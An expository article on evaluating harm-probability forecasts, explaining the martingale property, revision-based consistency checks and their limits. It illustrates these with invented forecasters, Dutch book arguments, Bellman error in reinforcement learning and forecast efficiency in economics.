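# Harm forecasts that update coherently but carry no information, and what consistency checks cannot show

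## What does a consistency check on a harm forecast test?

A harm forecast is a stated probability that a defined harm will occur by a fixed deadline, given the current state of some system. The harm may be a hurricane reaching a town, a patient dying within thirty days of surgery, or an automated agent making a payment it should not make. The forecaster usually revises the probability as the process unfolds. Some researchers now propose AI systems that would estimate the probability of harm before an action goes ahead, so the quality of such estimates has become a practical concern.

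Evaluators usually judge a forecaster by comparing stated probabilities with how often the harm occurs. The forecasts are calibrated if these agree, so that about one in ten of the cases given a 10% chance of harm end in harm. For a rare and serious harm, this comparison takes a long time, and the purpose of the forecast may be to prevent the harm altogether. Evaluators still have to decide whether to trust the forecasts, so they look for faults they can detect from the probabilities alone.

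A consistency check, as the term is used here, tests for predictable revision. An evaluator compares successive estimates of one event, without knowing the outcome, to see whether earlier estimates predict the later revisions. *Beliefs Across Time*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting by Denain and Steinhardt, describes a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday every Monday and a 20% chance every Tuesday. The Monday forecasts are right only if it rains on 80% of Fridays, and the Tuesday forecasts only if it rains on 20% of them, so at least one set is wrong however often it rains.

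### The martingale property

Let H be the event that the defined harm occurs by the deadline, and let Y be 1 if H occurs and 0 if it does not. At each stage t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the forecaster states an estimate pₜ of the probability of H. Let Fₜ be the forecaster's information set at that stage, meaning everything the forecaster takes into account when stating pₜ. This may be much less than everything there is to know.

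The numbers from here on come from one invented example. An automated agent completes 10,000 runs, and 200 of them (2%) end in harm. At stage 0 the run has not begun. At stage 1 a specific warning sign appears in 500 runs, and a broad flag appears in 2,500 runs, including all 500 with the sign. Stage 2 adds no new information, and the outcome becomes known after it.

| Runs | Number | Ending in harm | Harm rate |
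|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign and flag | 500 | 105 | 21% |
| Flag only | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Neither | 7,500 | 75 | 1% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Someone who sees only the flag finds that 125 of the 2,500 flagged runs are harmful (5%), compared with 75 of the 7,500 unflagged runs (1%). Someone who reads the sign finds that 21% of the 500 signed runs are harmful, compared with 95 of the other 9,500 (1%). The flag adds no predictive value once the sign is known, because the flagged runs have a harm rate above 1% only because they include the 500 signed runs. All these counts represent true long-run rates, so sampling error plays no part.

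If each estimate is the correct probability of H given the information set, two lines are enough to show how the estimates must behave:

pₜ = P(H | Fₜ) = E[Y | Fₜ]

E[pₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = E[ E[Y | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ ] = E[Y | Fₜ] = pₜ

The middle step of the second line uses the law of iterated expectations, by which averaging the averages of the subgroups gives the average of the whole. The result is the martingale property, which means that the expected next estimate, given what the forecaster now knows, equals the present one. (In probability theory, a martingale is any sequence that behaves this way, such as a gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets.) In the example, a forecaster who reads the warning sign goes to 21% in one run out of twenty and to 1% in the other nineteen, and 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%, the starting estimate. The estimate may move a long way, but at stage 0 the forecaster cannot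 expect it to move up or down on average.

### Where the property holds

The derivation assumes that the forecaster keeps all her earlier information. A forecaster who forgets can violate the property without reasoning badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the philosopher Talbott's example of a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is about 99% sure of it now. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten and will rely on how often she eats spaghetti in general, which is 10% of the time. She can predict that her estimate will drop, but she is right to keep it at 99% today. A monitor that discards its logs after an hour can violate the property for the same reason.

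The derivation also needs one fixed event. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, defines a probability sequence as an ordered set of forecasts for the same event, and requires a probability forecast to define its event precisely. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, also stress that the event stays the same while the data available to the forecaster change. "Harm within the next 24 hours" does not meet this condition, because it refers to a new event each day. If an agent will gain access to a payment system on Tuesday, its 24-hour risk may rise from 0.1% on Monday to 3% on Tuesday, and everyone may foresee the rise on Monday without anyone having made a mistake. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, distinguish fixed-event sequences, in which every forecast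 concerns the same observation, from rolling-event sequences, in which each forecast has its own observation, already known when the next forecast is due. They note that most statistical work on calibration has dealt with rolling events. *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* is an exception. It develops methods for forecasts revised many times for a single event and applies them to the US National Hurricane Center.

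Even with a fixed deadline, an evaluator can mistake a consistent forecast for an inconsistent one by looking only at runs where the harm has not yet occurred. For example, if a harm has a 1% chance of occurring in each half of the period, the correct estimate in those runs falls from 2% to about 1% by half-time. Because this fall is perfectly predictable among those runs, the evaluator may accuse the forecaster of inconsistency. But in the 1% of runs where the harm has already occurred, the estimate has risen to 100%, so the average across all runs is still 2%.

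### Two checks on the revisions

An evaluator cannot see the expectation in the formula, only a pile of estimates from many runs. Two simple consequences are open to inspection.

The check averages the forecast revision, pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, across runs, and this mean should be zero. A forecaster who goes from 80% to 20% every week has a mean revision of −60 percentage points and so fails the check.

A regression of revisions on current estimates should also have a slope of zero. Suppose a rain forecaster goes from 60% on Monday to 70% on Tuesday in half of all weeks, and from 40% to 30% in the other half. The mean revision is zero, but anyone who knows Monday's forecast can predict Tuesday's exactly. The slope is 1, because each extra percentage point on Monday goes with one more point of upward revision. If the forecaster instead went from 60% to 55% and from 40% to 45%, the slope would be minus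 one half, as happens when a forecaster overreacts at first and then partly reverses the change.

Economists used relatives of these checks long before anyone applied them to machines. Wilkinson and Ferro credit Nordhaus with showing, for forecasts of a quantity, that efficient revisions have mean zero and no correlation with one another. Foster and Stine regress the revision on several earlier forecasts at once, and every coefficient should be zero. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, brought the slope check to language models. They treat a model's first answer as its prior belief and its answer after extended reasoning as its posterior, have a second model rate both on a scale from 0 to 1, and fit

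Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

where Δb is the change in belief and ε the error. The estimate of β₁ is their score. Because no outcome appears in the formula, they could compute it for questions with no answer key, such as disputes about values.

A nonzero slope shows that something is wrong, but not which estimate is at fault. He et al. interpret a positive slope as entrenchment, a drift towards whatever the model already leaned to. The rain forecaster who moves from 60% on Monday to 70% on Tuesday might be doing that, or Monday's forecast might have been too cautious and Tuesday's exactly right. Both explanations produce the same regression line, and only checking whether it rained on those Fridays could distinguish them. Denain and Steinhardt note more generally that a violation of the martingale property does not show how to fix the forecasts.

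A slope of zero also does not establish the whole property, which requires the expected revision to be zero at every level of the current estimate. Suppose a forecaster tends to revise upwards by 5 points from 10%, downwards by 10 from 50% and upwards by 5 from 90%, in equal numbers of cases. The mean revision and the slope are both zero, yet the average revision can be predicted from the current estimate. Wilkinson and Ferro add that an evaluator can assess whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, but that a formal test of this requires further assumptions about how the revisions behave. They propose a different test that avoids those assumptions by using the probability integral transform, a standard method that converts calibrated forecasts into uniformly distributed numbers.

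Random error in the reported estimates makes the slope negative even for a sound forecaster. If today's figure is too high by chance, the next revision will tend to be downward because the error does not repeat. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests the beliefs of language-model agents for the martingale property. It deals with this problem by using the belief from one step earlier as an instrument, a stand-in for the current belief that does not share its error.

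### Why coherence over time, and how little it demands

So far the argument has assumed that the estimates are correct conditional probabilities. Philosophers have a separate argument that a forecaster's beliefs should be consistent over time, whether or not they are correct. It relies on a diachronic Dutch book, which is a set of bets made at different times that together lose money for certain, even though the forecaster considers each bet fair when making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis devised the construction and Teller first reported it, in 1973.

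The running example shows how it works. At stage 0 a forecaster believes that the warning sign has a 5% chance of appearing and that, if it appears, harm has a 21% chance. But the forecaster also plans to respond to the sign by stating only 11.5%. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells three bets at stage 0, at prices that the forecaster considers fair:

| Bet | Price in dollars | Payout in dollars |
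|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50 | 1,000 if the sign appears and harm follows |
| 2 | 199.50 | 210 if the sign does not appear |
| 3 | 4.75 | 95 if the sign appears |

The forecaster has paid 214.75 dollars. If no sign appears, bet 2 returns 210, for a loss of 4.75. If the sign appears, bet 3 returns 95, and the forecaster sells the bookmaker a fourth bet that pays 1,000 if harm occurs. The forecaster's probability of harm is now 11.5%, so the fair price is 115. Bets 1 and 4 cancel whether or not harm occurs, so the forecaster has taken in 95 + 115 = 210 and again loses 4.75.

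The bookmaker's profit comes from the gap between two of the forecaster's own numbers, 21% and 11.5%, so the bookmaker did not need to know how often the sign precedes harm. The bookmaker could not profit this way from a forecaster who wrongly thought the sign was meaningless and so stayed at 2% both before and after it appeared.

*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2022) derives the martingale property by applying coherence over time to a person's probabilities about their own future probabilities, without assuming any particular rule for changing one's mind. The bookmaker's scheme also has demanding conditions. The forecaster must decide in advance how to respond to each thing that might be learned; van Fraassen pointed out that without such a commitment, no strategy guarantees the bookmaker a profit. Someone must also be able to list those things beforehand, without gaps or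 overlaps. Gallow shows that where the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even a forecaster who follows conditionalization, the standard rule, which sets the new probability equal to the old conditional probability given the evidence. He concludes that the diachronic Dutch book arguments for that rule are invalid.

Real forecasters can seldom list in advance everything they might learn. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, considers a weather service whose official record contains one entry per day, rain or dry. By the second morning the service knows far more than the first day's entry, because stations around the world have been sending data all night, and nobody could have listed beforehand every message they might send. Vovk proves that coherence requires very little in this setting. The forecasts can be as erratic as you like, provided none gives probability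 zero to something that could happen. For any such forecasts and any sequence of outcomes, there is a possible arrangement of hidden information under which every forecast was the correct conditional probability and the whole history had a positive chance of occurring. So no betting scheme that is fair under every such arrangement can make a riskless profit from the forecaster.

A harm forecast can go from 2% to 60% and then to 1% and still be consistent. Suppose a message arrives in 3% of runs and raises the risk to 60%, while its absence lowers the risk to about 0.2%. A second message arrives in 40% of the runs where the first did and lowers the risk to 1%, while its absence raises the risk to about 99%. At each step, the probability-weighted average of the possible new forecasts equals the previous forecast, so one run with this history doesn't prove any fault in the forecaster.

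Repetition gives the consistency check its force. A correct forecaster who starts at 2% can reach 60% at the next stage in at most one run in thirty, since more frequent jumps would pull the average above 2%. If the jump happens in half of all runs, something is wrong with the forecasts. *Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) replaces the Dutch book with a betting test that uses repetition. An imaginary sceptic starts with one unit of money, may never go into debt, and trades tickets on future events at the forecaster's successive prices. A ticket on H bought at pₜ and sold at pₜ₊₁ earns the revision, so predictable revisions make the sceptic rich. The paper uses Ville's inequality, which gives the sceptic at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the money a hundredfold if the forecasts are correct.

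In the last trade of this game, the sceptic cashes in the final ticket for 1 or 0, according to what happened, instead of selling it at another of the forecaster's prices. A consistency check stops before this trade. Wilkinson and Ferro show that a fixed-event sequence is calibrated, in their sense, exactly when the estimates form a martingale *and* the last estimate equals the true probability of the event given the whole history of estimates. An evaluator can check the first condition before any harm has occurred, but checking the second requires outcomes, which a consistency check does not use. Vovk states in a 2023 paper that coherence alone establishes no connection between forecasts and reality.

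### Five forecasters

Five forecasters watch the same 10,000 runs, and all start at the base rate of 2%. The constant forecaster stays at 2% at every stage. The coarse forecaster sees only the broad flag, and at stage 1 moves to 5% in the flagged runs and 1% in the rest. The informed forecaster reads the specific warning sign at stage 1 and moves to 21% where it appears and 1% where it does not. The slow forecaster reads the same sign but moves only halfway at stage 1, to 11.5% or 1.5%, and the rest of the way at stage 2, although no new information has arrived. The coin-flip forecaster tosses a fair coin at stage 1, moves to 3% on heads or 1% on tails, and stays there.

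Every estimate at stage 0 is 2%, so the first revision has no slope and only its mean can be checked. That mean is zero for all five forecasters. For four of them, the second revision is zero in every run. The slow forecaster adds 9.5 points after stating 11.5% and subtracts 0.5 after stating 1.5%. These revisions also average zero over the 10,000 runs, but their slope is 1.

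## Why does a forecast that never changes pass the check?

The constant forecaster never revises its 2%, so its mean revision is zero and it passes the first check.

The slope takes one more line. Let Δᵢ be the revision in run i, pᵢ the estimate before it, and let a bar mark an average over all runs. The least-squares slope of revisions on current estimates is

slope = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

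If the estimates never change, the slope's numerator is zero. The denominator depends only on how much the estimates differ between runs. Suppose a forecaster gives every even-numbered run a 90% chance of harm and every odd-numbered run 1%, and never revises these estimates. The denominator is positive, so the slope is zero, even though the estimates have nothing to do with harm. Adding more runs doesn't expose the problem. The regression line fits the data perfectly, so the standard error is also zero, and the result looks both good and precise.

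The constant forecaster's estimates are all identical, so the denominator is also zero. The slope is then 0/0, which is undefined, and the evaluator has tested nothing. Software that replaces an undefined slope with zero would give the constant forecaster the same result as the informed one.

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is this ratio. They interpret a higher score as a language model responding less to new information, and they chose questions where new evidence should change a belief. But a model that ignored all the evidence and repeated its first answer to each question would score zero, the same as an ideal reasoner. A score of zero is evidence against entrenchment, the drift they set out to detect, but not evidence that the model used any new information.

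Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. He tests for weak efficiency, which counts only past forecasts as information. In 50 of his 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, successive revisions were positively correlated, as they are when a forecaster takes in news too slowly. An economist who published one number and never revised it would have shown no such correlation, despite using less information than any of the forecasters who failed.

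### Any constant passes until the outcomes arrive

Nothing in the algebra depends on the level of the forecast. Constants of 0.001%, 2% and 50% all have revisions of zero, and before any outcome is known an evaluator has no grounds for preferring one to another. The outcomes separate them at once:

| Constant forecast | Harmful runs expected in 10,000 | Harmful runs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 200 |
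| 2% | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 200 |

A constant forecast is calibrated only if it equals the base rate, which is 2% here. Vovk's betting game shows this in terms of money. The sceptic earns nothing by trading tickets with a forecaster who never changes the price, but he can profit from a wrong price by waiting for the outcomes. If he sells the 50% forecaster a one-dollar ticket on each run for 50 cents, he pays out a dollar in 2% of runs and keeps 48 cents per ticket on average. Against the 0.001% forecaster, he would buy tickets and gain about two cents on each, on average. At a price of two cents he has no such advantage, even though the 2% forecaster cannot tell a dangerous run from a safe one. A proper score such as the Brier score would reflect that weakness.

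### A forecast can move and still be unrelated to the harm

An evaluator might respond by requiring the forecast to move. The coin-flip forecaster meets that requirement by moving from 2% to either 3% or 1% at random. Its estimates form a martingale, since 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2%. It passes the check more clearly than the constant forecaster does, because its stage 1 estimates differ between runs, so the slope can be calculated and is zero.

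The coin has no connection with the harm, so the outcomes look like this:

| Coin | Runs | Forecast | Harmful runs expected | Harmful runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 100 |
| Tails | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 100 |

The expected total of 200 is right. The fault appears only when the evaluator groups the runs by forecast and finds a harm rate of 2% in both groups.

A more extreme version of this forecaster could pick one run in fifty at random, raise the forecast for those runs to 100%, and lower the rest to 0%. The average forecast is still 2%, so the martingale property holds, and the forecasts look decisive. Out of 10,000 runs, it would mark 200 as certain to end in harm, and about four of them would. The other harmful runs, about 196, would be among those it put at 0%.

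So estimates can form a martingale without being conditional probabilities of the harm. What is missing is Wilkinson and Ferro's second condition, a correct last estimate. If it holds at the last stage, T, then p_T = E[Y | F_T], and the martingale property gives

p_{T−1} = E[p_T | F_{T−1}] = E[ E[Y | F_T] | F_{T−1} ] = E[Y | F_{T−1}]

and the same step repeats back to p₀. Every estimate is correct if the last one is. But the outcome Y enters the argument only through p_T, and the coin-flip forecaster's p_T is wrong: it is 3% after heads, when the true probability is 2%.

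Any sequence of probabilities that forms a martingale gives the correct probabilities of *some* event. One such event is winning a lottery held at the end, with the last estimate as the chance of winning. The bold forecaster's estimates, for instance, are the correct probabilities that it picked the run. A forecaster can therefore pass the check while forecasting the wrong event, and only the step from the last estimate to the outcome connects the estimates to the harm.

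Outcomes expose all these forecasters, but a more strategic one could pass a test that checks forecasts against outcomes. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a result by Sandroni about a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. If a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster with no knowledge of the future can also pass it with high probability, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way. Fortnow and Vohra respond with a quick test that such a forecaster could fool only by solving computationally hard problems. The coin-flip forecaster has no such strategy, and a simple count in each group is enough to catch it.

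### The same gap in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A value function assigns to each state the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and it has to satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) | s ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is 1, given when a run ends in harm. With no discounting (γ = 1), the value of a state is the probability of harm from that state. Before the end, r is zero, so the equation becomes V(s) = E[V(s′) | s], which is the martingale property again. Any constant V satisfies this equation if the end states may take that value too.

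Fixing the value of the harmful end state at 100% is not enough. A run that has ended safely stays in the safe end state, so the equation there reads V = V and any number will do. In the running example, each column below satisfies the equation everywhere:

| State | True solution | False solution | Another false solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ended safely | 0% | 50% | 100% |
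| Warning sign | 21% | 60.5% | 100% |
| No warning sign | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Start | 2% | 51% | 100% |

The middle column is internally consistent, since 0.05 × 60.5% + 0.95 × 50.5% = 51%. Its only mistake is the value of a safe ending, which the equation carries back to the start. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) gives the general result that, for the probability of reaching a target, assigning 100% to every state always solves the equation, and the true probabilities are the smallest solution.

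*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves, for a related class of goals, that there are two ways to get a single solution, which are to set the value to zero wherever the process is permanently trapped without meeting the goal, or to discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the safe end state must have the value 0, because no other number equals 99% of itself. But a discounted value is no longer the probability of harm. A harm certain to occur in ten steps would get about 90%.

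### Bellman error and value error

Researchers can rarely measure the value error, the distance between an estimated value and the true one. Many have instead used the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue that the Bellman error is a poor replacement, for two reasons.

One reason is that errors cancel. If Δ is the value error and ε the Bellman error, then

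ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

so an error that neighbouring states share mostly disappears in the subtraction. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. An estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction at each state has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, though it is no less accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. The upper limit is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. For an undiscounted harm forecast, the cancellation is complete: an estimate that is 30 percentage points too high in every state, end states included, has no Bellman error at all.

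The other reason is missing data. Their toy example has two states, the first leading to the second, and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. If the first state is assigned a value of 99 and the second 100, the Bellman error on the dataset is zero, because the discount factor is 0.99 and 99 = 0.99 × 100, but the value error in the first state is 99. With values of 0 and −100, the Bellman error is 99 and the value error in the first state is zero. An evaluator who checks harm forecasts before the outcomes is in a similar position, because the step to the outcome is missing from every run.

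To see whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on five simulated robot tasks, using three methods. Bellman residual minimization reduces the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits the estimates to targets computed from an earlier copy of themselves. Monte Carlo estimation fits them to the rewards actually collected, so it learns from outcomes. In one experiment the data were a single complete run of 1,000 steps with nothing missing, which left cancellation as the main suspect. These are the average absolute errors on three of the tasks:

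| Task | Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bellman residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| HalfCheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| HalfCheetah | Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | Bellman residual minimization | 0.07 | 5.54 |
| Hopper | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Hopper | Monte Carlo | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Ant | Bellman residual minimization | 0.42 | 16.02 |
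| Ant | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Ant | Monte Carlo | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the ranking by Bellman error is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. On Ant, the two rankings agree. A low Bellman error can therefore accompany either high or low accuracy.

Missing data made Bellman error an even less reliable indicator of value error. Datasets collected with a noisier version of the policy under evaluation lacked many relevant steps. On HalfCheetah, moving from noise-free data to the noisiest dataset cut the mean squared Bellman error of residual minimization from 0.96 to 0.09, but raised its value error from 3% to 50% of the average true value. On the noisiest Humanoid dataset, residual minimization had a Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63%, while fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of about 484 and a value error of 10%.

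The same experiments show when the Bellman error is useful. For value functions trained by residual minimization, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 when the test data came from the policy itself. On slightly noisy test data, the correlation for the same functions was negative in all five tasks.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the warning and studied when it applies. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, reply that Bellman errors can identify good value functions if the data cover every state and action, the error estimates are accurate and some of the candidates have low errors. The usual estimate uses only the one next state that was observed, which biases it when the environment is noisy. They instead fit a regression to predict the average over possible next states. On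 four Atari games, they scored each method's choice of five candidates from 0% (the worst possible five) to 100% (the best). Their method averaged between 65% and 95% depending on the game, compared with 47% to 87% for the usual estimate. Their guarantee is of little use for a harm forecast checked before outcomes are known, because it requires full coverage and it too contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite without discounting.

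van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less. They group states by predicted value and require the Bellman equation to hold on average within each group. They call this a minimal requirement that does not guarantee accuracy, because recalibrating a prediction cannot restore information that the prediction never contained. Recalibration against outcomes could move a constant forecast from 50% to 2%, but it could not pick out the 500 runs with the warning sign. By 2026, *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* could describe the weakness of the Bellman error as well known.

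### When a constant is the right forecast

A forecast that never changes may still be the best one available. A ticket's chance of winning next week's lottery is the same on Friday as it was on Monday, so a forecaster who changed the estimate in between would be making a mistake.

The constant forecaster's 2% could be right in the same way. If runs with the warning sign ended in harm no more often than the others, the sign would be worthless and the informed forecaster would be wrong to react to it. The constant forecaster would give the same estimates whether or not the sign was worthless, so nobody could tell from them which was true. Counting harms among the 500 runs with the sign would settle it, since there would be about 10 if the sign were worthless and there are actually 105.

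A constant forecast is harder to defend when the harm can occur at any time before the deadline and people would see it happen. In any run where it has already happened, the estimate should be 100%. A forecaster who still gives 2% in every run has ignored an event that people saw, but the revisions still average zero.

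## How can a forecaster update correctly and still miss the warning signs?

The coarse forecaster changes its estimate when the broad flag appears, and the harm rates in the flagged and unflagged runs match its estimates, so it avoids the mistakes of both the constant forecaster and the coin-flip forecaster. But it can still miss warning signs, just as a doctor who takes a patient's temperature every hour but never orders a blood test can interpret every reading correctly and still miss what the blood test would show.

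### A smaller information set gives its own martingale

Let Fₜ now be everything on record at stage t, and let Gₜ be the part of the record that a less attentive forecaster uses. Suppose this forecaster states the correct probability given that part, qₜ = E[Y | Gₜ]. Then

E[qₜ₊₁ | Gₜ] = E[ E[Y | Gₜ₊₁] | Gₜ ] = E[Y | Gₜ] = qₜ

This is the earlier proof with G in place of F. The full record Fₜ does not appear in it, so the result holds no matter how much of that record the forecaster leaves out.

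The middle step requires nested information sets, meaning that Gₜ₊₁ contains everything in Gₜ. Over time the forecaster may split its groups of runs into smaller groups, but it may never merge groups that it could once tell apart. A forecaster who ignores the warning sign throughout meets this condition, but one who reads the sign and later loses it does not.

The coarse forecaster knows only the base rate at stage 0 and learns about the flag at stage 1. A quarter of the runs have the flag, so its expected next estimate at stage 0 is

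0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

which equals its present estimate. At stage 2 it changes nothing. Its stage 1 estimates differ between runs, so the slope exists, and it is zero. The constant forecaster is the extreme case of the same theorem, with an information set that never holds anything beyond the base rate.

The law of iterated expectations also connects the estimates of the two forecasters. If pₜ is the correct probability given the full record, then

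qₜ = E[pₜ | Gₜ]

so the coarse estimate is the average of the fuller estimates over all the runs that the coarse forecaster cannot tell apart. Among the flagged runs, this gives 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. Given the full record, none of those 2,500 runs has a 5% chance of harm. There are 500 at 21% and 2,000 at 1%, and the coarse forecaster gives them all the same number.

The loss matters once someone acts on the forecasts. Suppose an operator halts every run with an estimate of 10% or more. With the informed forecaster, she halts 500 runs and prevents 105 of the 200 harms. With the coarse forecaster, she halts none. If she lowered the threshold to 5%, she would prevent 125 harms but have to halt 2,500 runs, which is 20 for each harm prevented, compared with about five for the informed forecaster.

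Banks have a similar problem. A bank's value at risk is a loss that it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. To check these forecasts, analysts count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast and test whether those days occur independently of one another. *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows that one-day forecasts will have independent exceedances at the expected rate if they are correct given the information they use, and if that information accumulates over time and includes past outcomes. The check may therefore catch a bank that ignores its own past losses, but a bank that uses only the past returns of its whole portfolio can pass, as can one that models every risk factor separately. The check has this limit even though analysts see a new outcome every day, which an evaluator of harm forecasts does not before the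 deadline.

The average score does reflect the size of the information set, if the scoring rule suits the quantity being forecast. Holzmann and Eulert prove that a larger information set always gives correct forecasts a better expected score, unless the extra information leaves the forecasts unchanged. In one simulation of a market whose volatility changes from day to day, they compared a constant value-at-risk forecast with one based on past returns. Using past returns improved the average score by 31% at the 1% level and one day ahead, a calculation that required the outcomes as well as the forecasts.

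### Weak and strong efficiency

Economists have two standards for forecast revisions. Nordhaus's weak efficiency, introduced in the previous section, requires that past forecasts do not predict the revisions. *Here Is the News*, a study by Boero, Smith and Wallis of the outside forecasters the Bank of England surveys every quarter, describes a stricter standard called strong efficiency. It requires the revisions to be independent of all the information used in the previous forecast.

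Researchers rarely know what that information was, so they usually test a few candidates. Boero and her colleagues used the latest change in inflation or economic growth that the forecasters could have known about when they made their earlier forecast. If the forecasters had already taken this change into account, it should not help predict their next revision. The test does not need outcomes, which helps with economic growth because statisticians keep revising the official figures for years.

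Boero and colleagues count it as conclusive evidence against strong efficiency if a candidate variable predicts the revisions in this test, but they warn that if it does not, some other variable still might.

Trying more variables would not help with the coarse forecaster. Suppose an evaluator suspects that the warning sign matters and regresses the second revision on it. The coefficient is the average revision in runs with the sign minus the average in runs without it. The coarse forecaster revises nothing at stage 2, so both averages are zero and so is the coefficient. Any other variable in the record would also have a coefficient of zero, because the revisions don't vary.

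The difficulty lies partly in what "available information" means. Nordhaus presented forecast efficiency as a measure of the extent to which forecasts incorporate information, but a test on revisions measures only whether the information that gets into a forecast gets there on time. The coarse forecaster is strongly efficient with respect to the flag, which is all it uses, but not with respect to the full record. This inefficiency doesn't appear in its revisions.

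Economists had good reasons to want a test that works without a full record of what forecasters knew. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003), a study of fund managers' forecasts of British inflation, cites a proof by Abel and Mishkin that such tests remain valid when the researcher leaves out other variables that the forecasters knew. Valid here means that an efficient forecaster will still pass, but an inefficient one may pass too.

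### Taking the sign in late

The slow forecaster does use the warning sign, but it takes two stages to respond in full, and so it fails the check:

| Runs | Number | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 500 | 11.5% | 21% | +9.5 points |
| No warning sign | 9,500 | 1.5% | 1% | −0.5 points |

The revisions average zero, but there are only two different stage 1 estimates, so the regression line passes exactly through both groups and its slope is

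(9.5 − (−0.5)) / (11.5 − 1.5) = 10 / 10 = 1

A slope of 1 is a clear failure, because anyone who knows that the forecaster has just gone from 2% to 11.5% can predict that it will rise another 9.5 points. Yet its estimates are more useful than those of the constant and coarse forecasters, which pass. The operator would have halted the same 500 runs using its estimates as using the informed forecaster's, since 11.5% is already above her threshold. Even at stage 1, its Brier score is better than those of the constant and coarse forecasters.

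The slope depends on how late the forecaster is. Let k be the share of the full movement that it makes at stage 1. Its estimates in runs with and without the sign then differ by 20k points at stage 1, and its second revisions differ by 20(1 − k) points, so

slope = (1 − k) / k

The slope grows as a forecaster delays more of the update. It is about 0.11 for a forecaster who moves 90% of the way at once and 9 for one who moves only 10% of the way. But for a forecaster who does not move until stage 2, k = 0 and every stage 1 estimate is 2%, so the slope is undefined (0/0), as it was for the constant forecaster.

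Regressing the revisions on the warning sign, a variable outside the forecasts, detects a late response that the forecaster's own earlier estimates do not reveal. The coefficient is 20(1 − k) points, which is 10 for the slow forecaster and 20 for the one who waits until stage 2.

Even then, the evaluator has to know when the forecaster could first see the sign. If that was not until stage 2, the coefficient would still be 20 points, although the forecaster had responded correctly and at once. The fault would lie with whoever delivered the information late.

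An evaluator can make a similar mistake with the average of a panel. Suppose one forecaster receives the sign at stage 1 and another receives it at stage 2, and each updates fully as soon as it arrives. In runs with the sign, their average is 11.5% at stage 1 and 21% at stage 2. In the other runs, it is 1.5% and then 1%. These are the same as the slow forecaster's numbers, so the average fails the check even though each panel member used what it knew correctly. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a debate from the early 1980s over a related problem in tests that compare forecasts with outcomes. In those tests, a consensus forecast can look inefficient when each forecaster is efficient but has only part of the information.

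Delay is common in practice, and Nordhaus found it in nearly all his tests, as the previous section reported. According to Bakhshi and his colleagues, an efficient forecaster's successive forecasts of one event form a spiky path on a chart, because each change responds to news that nobody could have foreseen. They treat a smooth path towards the outcome as a sign that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly, though readers may well find it more reassuring. One event yields only a handful of revisions, so it takes several events to tell the two paths apart reliably. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered how far researchers can pool revisions from different events.

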